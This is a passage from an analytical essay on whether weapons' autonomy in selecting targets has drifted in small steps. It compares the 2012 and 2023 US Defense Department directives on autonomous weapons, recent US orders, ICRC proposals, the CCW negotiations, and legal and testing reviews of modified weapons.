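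**Operators use an old permission in new conditions.** A crew with a half-hour-old sighting of a warship may have the same orders as a crew with a five-minute-old one. Neither the missile nor the rule has changed, so a review of either would find no change. Patriot's automatic functions suited a sky with many hostile missiles, but in 2003 the sky over Iraq was full of allied aircraft, and a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado.

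**The weapon exceeds what it was allowed to do.** A faulty seeker or the wrong software could send the weapon outside its search area, or make it attack something it should ignore. This malfunction becomes part of drift only if people get used to it and stop correcting it. The result of an attack is a poor guide to whether the weapon exceeded its limits. For example, the Exocets that apparently switched to the Atlantic Conveyor stayed within their limits, even though they hit a ship their pilots had not chosen.

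### The argument for drift

The argument has four premises:

1. Weapons' discretion grew.
2. It grew in small steps.
3. People judged each step against the last one and not against the starting point.
4. They would have refused the whole change if somebody had proposed it at once.

If all four are true, a series of reasonable approvals could have produced a result that nobody wanted. Small increases in discretion alone would be ordinary piecemeal development.

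### Did discretion grow?

The answer differs from one bound to another.

| Bound | Change since the 1980s | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Area | No clear growth | TASM might have to look for a ship across thousands of square nautical miles; the Molniya at Zaporizhzhia reportedly had one petrol station as its destination |
| Time | Longer for some weapons | Harpy NG outlasts Harpy, but many newer munitions fly for under an hour |
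| Target class | Wider | Ships and radars, then armoured vehicles, then propane tanks and, by one developer's account, people |
| Number of attacks | Wider in places | One bomb could release forty submunitions by 1999; STM describes tests for Kargu-2 swarms of up to 20 |
| Ability to recall | Gained, then partly lost | Harop and Switchblade operators could call off an attack; jamming removes that option |
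| Duty to ask | Gained, then partly lost | Most makers still advertise human approval, but a drone without a link cannot request it |

Target classes have clearly widened, and so have the places where armies expect to use these weapons. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 munitions and found that makers advertise 18 of them for use in populated areas, whereas Harpy's designers intended it for air-defence sites. But operators choose the targets for most of those 18, so the figure is better evidence of where people plan to fight than of which targets the software may choose.

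Whether the record shows drift also depends on the starting date. Discretion has clearly grown since 1943. It has also grown since about 2012, when the newest loitering munitions sent video to an operator who picked the target. Growth since the 1980s is much less clear, because Harpy could already search a large area for hours and attack without human approval.

### Were the steps small?

Many of the steps that widened discretion were small. HARM covered more radar frequencies than Shrike, Harpy NG could stay in the air longer than Harpy, and last-mile software finished an attack that a pilot had begun. But TASM was a large step, because it flew about four times as far as Harpoon and also gained a search pattern. Taking the radio out of a drone is also a large step, because it removes both the operator's ability to recall the drone and the requirement that the drone ask first.

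A small engineering change can also have large consequences for people on the ground. Suppose a drone's software can keep following a marked vehicle after the link fails. A new version finds the vehicle again if it passes behind a building, and a later one accepts a looser match so that it loses fewer targets. The code has changed very little, but the drone may now attack a vehicle that no operator saw. Koops's point about apparently linear change applies here, because at some stage the software goes from following a target a person chose to selecting one itself, and the version numbers don't show when this happens.

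### What did people compare each step with?

On the road in the earlier example, six other vehicles arrive each hour and the software mistakes one in 50 for the target. If the first version of a weapon searches for 15 minutes and each new version searches 25 percent longer than the last, the search lasts about two hours and 20 minutes after ten upgrades. The chance of at least one false match rises from 3 percent to 24 percent, although no upgrade increases it by more than 25 percent of its previous value.

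Reviewers might approve all ten versions if they asked only whether each was much worse than the one before it, but with a fixed ceiling of 5 percent they would approve the first two and refuse the third.

There is little public evidence on whether reviewers judged real weapons against a fixed ceiling or against earlier weapons, but some of it suggests a fixed ceiling. British rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to identify the target, whatever earlier missiles had done. The Navy's goal was for 90 percent of TASMs to hit the original ship. Work says the officials who rejected LOCAAS worried that it would hit the wrong things, and he doesn't describe them comparing it with an earlier weapon.

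Other evidence suggests that people use existing weapons as a reference point. Scharre and Horowitz argue against broad definitions of autonomy partly by pointing to weapons already in service. Watts notes that the United States told the UN's expert group that there had been "substantial State practice" in using autonomous functions for decades. Neither argument was made as part of approving a weapon, so they show that people can reason this way, but they don't show that a review board did.

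Weapons reviewers also get less feedback than NASA did. Engineers could work out what had gone wrong with a shuttle's seals after it returned. A loitering munition destroys itself and often its records. If its software would have attacked a school bus but no bus came past, nobody finds out. Vaughan's process requires a series of warnings that officials examine and accept, and searching weapons may produce very few. Rasmussen's account seems to fit better because it allows a defence to disappear unnoticed.

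### Would anybody have refused the whole change?

This premise is the most speculative, because it concerns a proposal nobody made. For radars, the history counts against it. In the 1980s Israel and the United States each set out to build a weapon that would wait over an area and attack radars by itself. Most of the widening in discretion came in that single step. The Pentagon later cancelled its version, Tacit Rainbow, but the reasons were delays and cost.

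The record shows some evidence of drift in weapons that attack vehicles. LOCAAS combined a long flight, a wide search and no data link, and the Pentagon never deployed it. It is unclear whether that combination has since returned gradually. Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but their maker says that an operator decides on each target.

In 2022, Russia was already striking Ukrainian cities with missiles and drones that fly to coordinates, so there is little reason to think its commanders would have refused a self-targeting drone if one had been available.

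The premise also assumes that the same people could have refused the whole change. No institution has authority over all the world's guided weapons, so of course nobody reviewed their combined development. Israel built Harpy, the United States gave up TASM, Britain added a laser mode to Brimstone, and Russia sent out drones without antennas. No single government made all these decisions, though they can look like one process when placed on the same timeline. The charge of drift is more serious against a single ministry or programme that could have tracked how its own decisions added up and didn't.

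The public record therefore supports the claim that discretion grew somewhat, in many small steps. It does not establish that officials judged each step against the previous one, or that they would have refused the full change if it had been proposed at the start. Those two facts would distinguish drift from piecemeal development. The war in Ukraine is the best candidate for drift, because each army moved within about three years from software that finished a pilot's attack to trials of drones that choose a target. But nobody outside the two governments knows what their officials reviewed.

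### Why discretion widened

Loss of radio links is the best-documented cause. It explains both last-mile guidance and the drones without antennas. Jamming first removes the operator's ability to call off an attack, and designers then add software so that the drone can attack anyway. But lost links don't explain Harpy, whose designers were responding to radar crews who switched off their sets.

The speed of combat explains why militaries delegated decisions to defensive weapons much better than it explains why they delegated them to weapons that search for targets. Bode traces automatic air defences to the 1960s, when militaries feared that existing systems could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Operators of automatic air defences may have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire. A munition that circles for hours faces no such time pressure until the end, when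 a target radar may come on for just a few seconds.

Armies also have a strong reason to let one operator oversee many weapons, because they can buy cheap munitions faster than they can train pilots. Bode and Watts put the likely cost of a Switchblade 300 at around $50,000, compared with about $140,000 for a Hellfire, a missile that larger drones carry. But there is still little public evidence of one person supervising many self-targeting weapons in combat.

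This arrangement could widen discretion without a rule change. If 20 drones each request one approval over ten minutes, their operator has an average of 30 seconds for each. The operator still approves every attack, as the procedure requires, but has less and less chance to disagree. That would be close to Snook's practical drift.

Jamming makes supervised attacks expensive, and flying every drone by hand is exhausting and dangerous. These pressures resemble the ones in Rasmussen's model. Rasmussen thinks a safety campaign can counter such pressures, but only while people keep it up.

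The evidence about rivalry is mixed. Watts told the parliamentary inquiry that British policy appears to assume that Britain must respond in kind if its adversaries develop more autonomous weapons, and warned that this could become self-reinforcing. Yet rivalry did not stop the Ministry of Defence from cancelling Fire Shadow, a British loitering munition that was in trials by 2008, at a loss of £95 million. Doubts about its reliability had already prevented a planned deployment to Afghanistan in 2012. The effect of rivalry is easier to see in Ukraine, where each army's jamming gives the other a direct reason to rely less on operators.

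Cheap software changes make every step toward wider discretion easier, as Golden Horde's editable priorities showed. This helps explain how the steps could become smaller and more frequent, but not why anyone would want to take them.

It is easy to find diplomats arguing from precedent, but harder to show that precedent caused a particular decision. The most ambitious claim about drift also centres on precedent and concerns the standard of human control itself.

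### Can practice lower the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of adding sensor-based targeting to weapons have set precedents for an "acceptable" quality of human control, and that nobody has openly acknowledged or scrutinised those precedents. The theory behind this argument comes from an earlier paper, Bode and Huelss's *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), which criticises scholars for concentrating on deliberation when they explain where norms come from. Norms, meaning shared understandings of what is appropriate, can also develop from what people repeatedly do.

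In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) argues that a reduced human role comes to seem normal and appropriate through the repeated practices of people who design weapons, train crews and operate the systems. Most of this work happens out of public view. Participants in the UN talks then ignore these practices, distance themselves from them or speak of them approvingly, but do not scrutinise them.

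The British Ministry of Defence once defined a fully autonomous weapon as a machine able to understand "higher-level intent". Watts criticises that definition, since withdrawn, for setting a standard that technology might never meet. Whatever the definition's purpose, no weapon in service meets it, so existing weapons can escape attention.

In her 2025 paper, Bode extends the argument to air defences, loitering munitions and software that helps staff find targets or compare plans. People remain involved in all three, but she thinks the quality of their control has declined. Air-defence operators used to run their systems actively and now mostly supervise them. They may have nothing useful to do for long periods and then have to act within seconds. She connects such problems to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003.

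Bode concludes that the current norm accepts reduced control and "is not intentional", because it results from what many states have done gradually over decades. Two years earlier, Bode and Watts called this normalisation "perhaps inadvertent". The newer wording is firmer, but the evidence about weapons comes from the same catalogues and case studies.

That evidence gives good reason to doubt that a person in the loop always has much control. It is weaker evidence that the standard of human control has fallen, because showing a fall requires an earlier standard for comparison. A submarine crew in 1943 could do nothing about a torpedo after firing it, and Harpy's users had less control over each attack than users of the later Switchblade.

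The argument for drift also risks being circular. If researchers infer what states consider acceptable from the weapons states use, they cannot then cite those weapons as independent evidence that the standard has changed. Better evidence would be a requirement or legal review that justified less supervision by pointing to an earlier weapon. The American remark about decades of state practice comes close, but it was an argument in a negotiation, not a decision about a weapon.

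### Were these open choices?

Many of the steps were public, and at least some people expected them. IAI calls Harpy "fully autonomous", and GAO published its doubts about TASM before the Navy committed to production. Bode and Watts record that in January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, called the use of loitering munitions without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step". Three years later he described tests of such a weapon.

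But people who call a step inevitable are announcing it without defending it as a choice. Official statements can also leave the public unsure whether anyone has taken the step. Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, said in October 2022 that Ukraine already conducted "fully robotic operations". In another statement that Bode and Watts quote, he said of weapons that attack without human assessment, "We have not crossed this line yet". He may have meant different kinds of operation.

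Bode's claim is also compatible with open choices at each step, because it is about the standard that emerges from all the steps together. Engineers, ministers and commanders can each know exactly what they are approving without ever discussing the combined effect. Open choices therefore show that people made decisions, but not that anyone assessed those decisions together.

### Does greater precision answer the worry?

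The United States has argued at the UN that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians and help carry out commanders' intentions. If so, results might improve even if people have less control over each attack. Bode and Watts reply that precision is relative and politicised, and that manufacturers have a commercial interest in promoting it. A munition may also hit exactly what its software selects even though nobody knew at launch what the target would be or where.

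They take this point too far when they compare the munitions with inaccurate explosive weapons that have effects over a wide area. Some munitions could strike anywhere within 50 kilometres, a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres. But the Kargu-2 and Lancet-3 carry at most 1.3 and 3 kilograms of explosive payload, which can damage only a tiny part of such a circle. Uncertainty about where the attack will come does extend across the whole area. That matters a great deal to anyone there who might resemble a target, but it is a different problem from a large blast.

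Rasmussen gives a better reason for caution. When engineers increase a safety margin, people tend to adapt and use up some of it. He cites radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. In the shipping example, a crew with a better seeker could fire on older sightings. Better recognition reduces harm only if commanders do not fully offset it by launching in worse conditions.

Drift could have occurred even if harm really did fall, because people can fail to review a change that turns out well.

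### Do the withdrawals show the limits working?

TASM, LOCAAS and laser-guided Brimstone are the best evidence that discretion did not only widen, since in each case a military took discretion away or declined to grant it. Other cancellations are less relevant, because Fire Shadow's reliability problems and Tacit Rainbow's delays and costs don't show whether officials objected to the discretion those weapons would have had.

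The relevant withdrawals were also conditional. Brimstone kept the radar mode that the RAF reportedly used in Libya, and the Navy's objections to TASM carried less weight once better seekers arrived. All three cases come from the United States and Britain, where audits and official histories provide a public record. Russia and China may or may not have comparable cases that outsiders cannot see.

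In the clearest cases, people applied a standard that did not come from earlier weapons. The US Navy held back Harpoon in 1991 because neutral ships were sailing among enemy ones, and British forces in Afghanistan needed a person to identify each target. Rasmussen similarly recommends making the boundary of safe operation explicit and visible to the people working near it. Ukraine's official position, that a person must select what a weapon attacks, could serve as such a boundary. But a drone crew would also need to know whether it permits software that finds a lost vehicle again and might find a similar one instead.

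## Official rules on who selects the target, and how they changed

From 2012 to 2023, the US Department of Defense required designers to ensure that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it would attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. A drone that lost contact with its operator could continue towards the vehicle the operator had marked, but could not switch to another one nearby. The directive that replaced this text in January 2023 does not state this requirement.

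That omission bears most directly on target reselection, but the two texts differ in many other places, and not all in the same direction.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Weapons on unmanned platforms must not select new targets | No equivalent sentence | Disputed |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement | Unclear |
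| Specific target group | Term used but not defined | A discrete group; a class or type does not qualify | Tighter |
| Limits on an engagement | An intended timeframe | An intended timeframe, area and other constraints | Tighter |
| A weapon that cannot keep to those limits | Must stop or "seek" an operator's input | Must stop or "obtain" an operator's input | Tighter |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed platforms and installations on the spot | Also networked defence, and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Looser |
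| Standard for testing and training | Must "ensure" that weapons work as intended | Must "provide sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser |
| Risk to things that are not targets | No separate check | Senior review must check it before development | Tighter |
| Systems that are not weapons | Not mentioned as a category | Expressly outside the directive | Looser, or a clarification |

Since 2023, the directive has required a weapon to stay within the area its commander intends, as well as the intended time. Under the 2012 text, a weapon could have finished its attack on time but far from where its commander expected it to strike. The directive sets no maximum for either the time or the area, so a commander who intends a three-hour search over thousands of square miles complies as fully as one who allows two minutes over a single road.

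Replacing "seek" with "obtain" matters for a weapon with no working link. A drone that could not finish as intended once had to "seek additional human operator input before continuing". It could arguably have sent a request, received no reply because of jamming, and continued. Now it must obtain that input, so a drone that cannot do so has to break off.

Other edits lowered the standard of proof. The 2023 glossary adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. This is more candid than the old promise to "ensure" good behaviour, which no test programme could guarantee. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so somebody has to choose one. In the earlier shipping example, one reviewer might accept an average of 0.06 wrong ships available to hit and another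 might reject it, and both would be following the directive.

The 2023 definitions shorten the 2012 term "human operator" to "operator". This change does not allow software to take over the role, because both glossaries define an operator as a person.

### The missing sentence

Suppose an armed drone carries two missiles, its operator has marked one lorry, and a jammer then cuts the link. Both versions of the directive allow the drone to attack the marked lorry. If the versions differ, it is over whether the drone may also attack a second lorry that nobody marked.

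A defender of the 2023 text can argue that the old sentence about lost communications had become redundant because the drafters replaced it with a rule that covers every situation. A drone that picks the second lorry by itself meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, whatever its maker calls it. The Department of Defense now exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", and it expressly requires senior review for weapons with both kinds of mode. The 2012 text did not specify how to treat these mixed weapons.

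The old sentence may also have been weaker than the word "must" suggests. It was in the paragraph that let semi-autonomous weapons skip senior review, and the next paragraph required senior officials to approve any weapon outside those terms. So the 2012 rules probably didn't forbid a drone designed to hunt for new targets after losing its link, but required senior approval for it, as the current rules do.

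The argument that the Pentagon loosened the rule depends on the difference between design and intention. The 2012 sentence concerned what the drone would do once the link failed, which an engineer could test by cutting the link. The 2023 exemption depends on how people intend the weapon to function. Suppose a drone's software uses a fairly loose match to find a marked vehicle again after it passes behind a building. Nobody intends the drone to attack a different vehicle, so under the exemption it has no autonomous mode and needs no senior review. If it attacks the wrong lorry, it would have broken a specific design rule under the 2012 text. Under the 2023 text, the attack is a failure, and the general duty is to keep such failures to an acceptable level.

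Some of the old protection survives in more general language. The 2023 definition of failure still lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes, and weapons must work as expected against enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing to that standard would therefore include a lost link. The directive also adopted the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If no signal can reach a drone, its own software would have to disengage or deactivate it.

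Both sides are partly right. The directive changed very little for drones deliberately built to hunt for targets after losing their link. But for drones that might switch targets by mistake, it replaced a rule that specifically addressed the problem with a general one that leaves more to the judgement of programme staff. This loosening is modest but real, and it affects a behaviour that jamming has since made common.

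The rule only ever applied to weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms", so it did not cover a missile fired from a crewed aircraft. Loitering munitions are hard to classify, because the same paragraph lists platforms and munitions separately, and a Switchblade could count as either.

Officials rewrote the document and a deputy secretary of defence approved it, so the edit itself was not an example of drift. The official whose office handled the revision said it made no major change in policy, which suggests that he did not see the deletion as new permission. But the directive gives no reason for removing the sentence, and a contractor who compares the two texts could reasonably conclude otherwise.

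### From "determination" to "identification"

In ordinary English, determining that a target is to be attacked is a decision, while a sensor could identify a target for attack. The change from "determining" to "identifying" might therefore seem to shrink the human part of target selection. An operator who only points out a tank has "identified" it, and perhaps no longer has to decide that it should be attacked.

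The same change can also make the rules stricter. If selecting a target only means identifying it, more weapons count as autonomous and need senior review. It was easier to keep a missile out of that category under the 2012 wording, because it is easier to deny that a missile "determines" anything than to deny that it identifies a target.

Read too broadly, though, the new definition conflicts with the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which may use automation for "acquiring, tracking, and identifying potential targets". If all identification were selection, no such weapon could exist. The drafters presumably meant that the weapon may recognise candidates, while a person identifies the ones to attack. Both versions of the directive also require the operator to keep control over "the decision to select" targets, so the 2023 text still treats selection as a decision, even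 though its glossary no longer includes the word that conveyed this.

The United Nations working text, the rolling text from the GGE on LAWS, divides the steps differently. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target", which separates identification from selection. A government that uses US definitions could agree to this wording but understand it differently. The UN text suits networks of weapons better because it covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, which could include the planning software that sends a drone its target.

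The 2023 definition of "specific target group" was a clearer improvement. Under the 2012 text, an official could have argued that "the enemy's tanks in this valley" was a specific group and that a weapon sent to find them was semi-autonomous. The new definition rules out that argument, but it doesn't specify how closely a group must stay together.

The definition of an unintended engagement also changed. In 2012 it covered damage to people or objects that "human operators" did not intend as targets. It now covers the use of force against anything that "commanders or operators" did not intend as a target. Because the definition no longer requires damage, a near miss can now count. But the addition of commanders strengthens the case that a missile's switch to a second radar is not an unintended engagement.

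### Exemptions for weapons that defend machines

The 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons if they protected crewed installations, or the crewed ships and vehicles that carried them, from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption did not cover selecting humans as targets. The 2023 text has the same effect because it limits the exemption to "materiel targets", meaning equipment.

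Its extension to networked defence reflects how air defences now work. A base may rely on a launcher several miles away and a radar at a third site, and it would be odd to treat the launcher as more autonomous because of the distance. But distance affects what a supervisor can see. A sailor beside a ship's gun has at least some view of its target, which a supervisor miles from the launcher may not have.

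The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels is a larger step. People accept automatic defences largely because the alternative may be the death of a crew, and a drone boat has no crew. Yet the wording is broader than for crewed ships. Weapons that protect a crewed ship are exempt only if they are for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", while the clause on uncrewed vessels refers only to "defending" them. On a literal reading, a supervised gun on a drone boat could skip senior review in circumstances where the same gun on a destroyer could not. The difference may be a drafting accident, but the directive's flow chart repeats it.

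Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an American effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. If such a craft carried a gun for shooting down drones that attacked it, the exemption might cover the gun, but a weapon meant for attacking other boats would still need review. A small fast boat approaching the jet ski could be a threat or a fishing boat, and the classification might depend on the craft's own software.

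Limiting targets to equipment does not keep people safe either, because aircraft and boats have people in them. In 2003, a Patriot battery defending against missiles shot down a British Tornado, an aircraft that counts as materiel. However, the exemption removes only one layer of scrutiny. An operator must be able to intervene, and lawyers and testers still examine the weapon.

For weapons that do go to senior review, the 2023 text added a useful requirement that officials verify, before development, that the weapon's design and planned use, including its "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to non-targets. A crew faces the same question when merchant ships are in the acquisition basket. The 2012 list had no check this direct. But homing missiles that count as semi-autonomous, the weapons in the shipping example, never go through this review.

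### The update due in September 2026

The 2012 text stood for just over ten years, with only administrative edits in 2017. Its successor may not last as long. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

As of early December 2026, no public announcement or news report had confirmed that the Pentagon had issued the update. Officials may have finished a new version without releasing it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress may learn of an update before the public does.

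The memorandum gives little guidance on who should select targets. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests lighter review. It also calls for systems that are reliable and controllable, and that respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A drone whose operator can call off an attack would fit that definition even if the operator did not choose the target. The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is central to both directives. The phrase may still remain, since the memorandum orders an update rather than a repeal.

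A separate clause of the memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on. In February 2026 the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, an American AI company, over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other things. Under the clause, a supplier could still refuse to sell, but it could not enforce its own view of target selection by switching a system off. That leaves the directive, the law of war and commanders' orders as the limits, so the wording of the update matters more.

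Yearly reviews could limit drift by making somebody look at the rules regularly, which did not happen publicly between 2012 and 2023. But they could also allow drift if reviewers compare each edition only with the previous year's. Those reviewers would never see the lost-communications sentence, because it was already gone from the text they started with.

Just Security called for the update to set a clearer limit on target groups and to settle how the directive applies to AI that plans operations and recommends attacks. The second request is probably more urgent, given what has emerged about American doctrine.

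### When people monitor what AI starts

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that unpublished US targeting doctrine describes a future in which people monitor actions that AI starts. If those actions are limited to moving a surveillance drone or listing possible targets, a person can still make every decision to attack. But if the AI can start an attack while a person watches and can intervene, the system is a supervised autonomous weapon under the directive and needs senior review unless a defensive exemption applies.

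The 2023 directive leaves a gap between these two cases because it expressly does not apply to autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems". On a narrow reading, software that ranks targets and sends the best one to a missile might fall outside the directive, and the missile could again have a target that no person selected. Monitoring does not obviously solve this problem, because the directive does not settle whether someone who lets a proposed attack go ahead after a few seconds, without objecting, has selected the target.

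Because the doctrine is unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether it describes present practice or something planners expect later. The report therefore does not prove that American forces have handed target selection to software. It matters because that change, if it happens, may happen through doctrine for staff and headquarters while public debate concentrates on the definition of a weapon.

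Congress also took up target selection in the House and Senate defence bills of 2026. A statute would differ from the directive mainly in who could undo it. A deputy secretary of defence approved both the 2012 and 2023 versions, and a successor can replace them without a vote in Congress. If Congress had put the lost-communications rule into law, the Pentagon could not have dropped it by revising the directive.

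The armed forces are meanwhile reorganising around these weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command at the Marine base at Quantico on 30 September, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command was meant to bring military drone operations together, but two months later it was still a proposal with deadlines attached, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Without any change to the directive, a single command could make practice more consistent, for example by giving every drone unit the same instructions for a lost link, or could equally spread a permissive instruction to every unit at once.

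### Allies and the Red Cross

Britain's position resembles the American one more than its wording suggests. In a 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. A weapon two hours into a search might therefore be acceptable if someone had set its area, duration and target class carefully enough. The British statement and the American directive both rely on the word "appropriate", and neither government has specified the minimum human involvement it requires.

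In 2021, NATO adopted general principles for the responsible use of AI that include accountability and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it leaves rules on target selection to its members. Allies fighting together could use similar munitions under different national rules.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest by target type, area, duration, situation and scale of use. In a working paper for UN talks that began in August, the ICRC (2026) also proposed to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

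That last phrase comes from the law of war, under which an object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, whereas a school becomes a military objective only through use, for instance if soldiers fire from it. It stops being one when they leave. The distinction suits machines because a sensor may recognise the shape of a tank but can seldom tell what people are doing inside a building. One objection is that the rule would make autonomous weapons nearly useless against the many modern fighters who drive ordinary pick-up trucks, but the ICRC presumably intends that restriction.

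Applied to the same cases, the American directives and the ICRC's proposals give quite different results.

| Case | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone loses its link and continues to the marked vehicle | No senior review | No senior review | Probably outside the rules, since a person selected the target |
| Drone is designed to take another vehicle if its link fails | Senior review | Senior review | Only vehicles that are military by nature, within set limits |
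| Munition searches for air-defence radars | Probably senior review | Senior review | Permitted within set limits, if predictable |
| Supervised gun on a drone boat shoots down attacking drones | Senior review | No senior review | Permitted within set limits, if predictable |
| Drone searches for fuel tanks at a civilian petrol station | Senior review | Senior review | Banned |
| Drone searches for soldiers | Senior review | Senior review | Banned |

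The American columns contain no bans. The exclusion of human targets, often read as a prohibition, only removes a weapon from the defensive exemption. A weapon that targets soldiers must comply with the law of war and needs approval from senior officials, which the directive allows them to give. According to Just Security, the natural reading is that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. Just Security knows of no reports to the contrary.

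An outsider can check a target list against what a weapon hit. A review process can respond to circumstances that no list foresaw, but an outsider has to trust the reviewers. The ICRC's case for acting early is less convincing. The ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before those weapons were widespread, but the same paper describes autonomous weapons as already here and spreading fast. Blinding lasers were also much easier to tell apart from weapons that armies wanted to keep.

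### A night in Geneva

These proposals could be taken up in UN talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Since 2023 the experts in those talks had been working under a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). In September 2025, 42 states declared jointly that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By November 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The two figures measure different things, because being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than asking for them.

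At the review conference that month, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority at the start of the week. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions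 and restrictions" had been deleted.

Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result a defeat. He may be too gloomy about the word "elaborate", because the UN has used it before in mandates that produced binding treaties, including the 2024 convention on cybercrime. Moving from "a set of elements" to "an instrument" is also some progress, and the Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward". The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious. Without those words, the experts could meet their mandate with a document that restates existing law and sets no limit on what a weapon may select.

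Negotiators have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. It could still include the rolling text's rule against a weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters and the ICRC's limits on targets, but any of the convention's 128 parties can block either one.

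## Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the limits on which targets they may select depend mostly on the officials who approve each weapon. Those officials approve a particular version, which may not stay in service for long. An update can let a loitering munition search for longer or recognize more types of target, and a commander can send an unmodified one to a much busier area.

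In the United States, officials can re-examine a changed weapon through a legal review, testing or a senior review. These processes differ in which weapons they cover and what comparisons they use.

| Review | Weapons covered | What prompts a new look | What reviewers compare the weapon with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | An intended modification | The law |
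| Testing | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | A change to the weapon or to the conditions of use | Often the previous version |
| Senior review | Autonomous, with some exemptions | A substantial difference from what officials approved | The version that passed senior review |

### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not specify how much modification makes a weapon new. ICRC guidance from 2006 advises states to review modified weapons as well.

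Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell what the lawyers examined. It also doesn't bind several of the countries whose weapons matter most here. Britain, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Turkey are not.

The United States reviews weapons under its own rules. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but did not mention modifications. Its 2023 directive is clearly stricter because it expressly requires a legal review of an intended "modification", but it does not specify how small a change the lawyers may ignore.

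Legal review has a big advantage for a weapon that changes in small steps. Lawyers compare each version with the law, so it should make no difference how permissive the last version was. But they assess whether people could use the weapon lawfully, not whether its discretion has grown. A munition that searches for military radars might be lawful with a search time of ten minutes and still lawful with one of nine hours.

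Lawyers also depend on others to tell them how and where the armed forces will use the weapon. If a review of the original Brimstone had assumed the missile would be fired at columns of Soviet tanks, that review would have been little help in judging the missile's use on an Afghan road.

### Testing after an update

Testers describe a weapon partly by its operating states. A simple loitering munition might have five: flying to an area, searching, tracking a target, attacking and aborting. A grid called the state transition matrix shows which state can follow which. With five states, there are 20 possible moves from one to another, and the designers would rule out most of them.

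Target reselection can be a single entry in this grid. Suppose the first version of the munition aborts whenever it loses its target, and an update lets it return from tracking to searching. The munition still has the same five states, but it can now attack a different target.

| Update | Change to the grid | Testing under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon can wait over an area before it searches | A new state and several new moves | Tailored tests of the new state |
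| The weapon can search again after losing its target | One new move | Possibly a new operational test of the whole weapon |
| The recognition software accepts a looser match | None | A check that critical safety features have not got worse |
| The search area grows by 10 percent | None | A check that critical safety features have not got worse |

The rules therefore catch new behaviours fairly well but are weaker at catching expansions of existing ones. An official could argue that a looser match "revises" the searching state, which would also call for tailored tests, but the directive's definitions do not settle whether it does.

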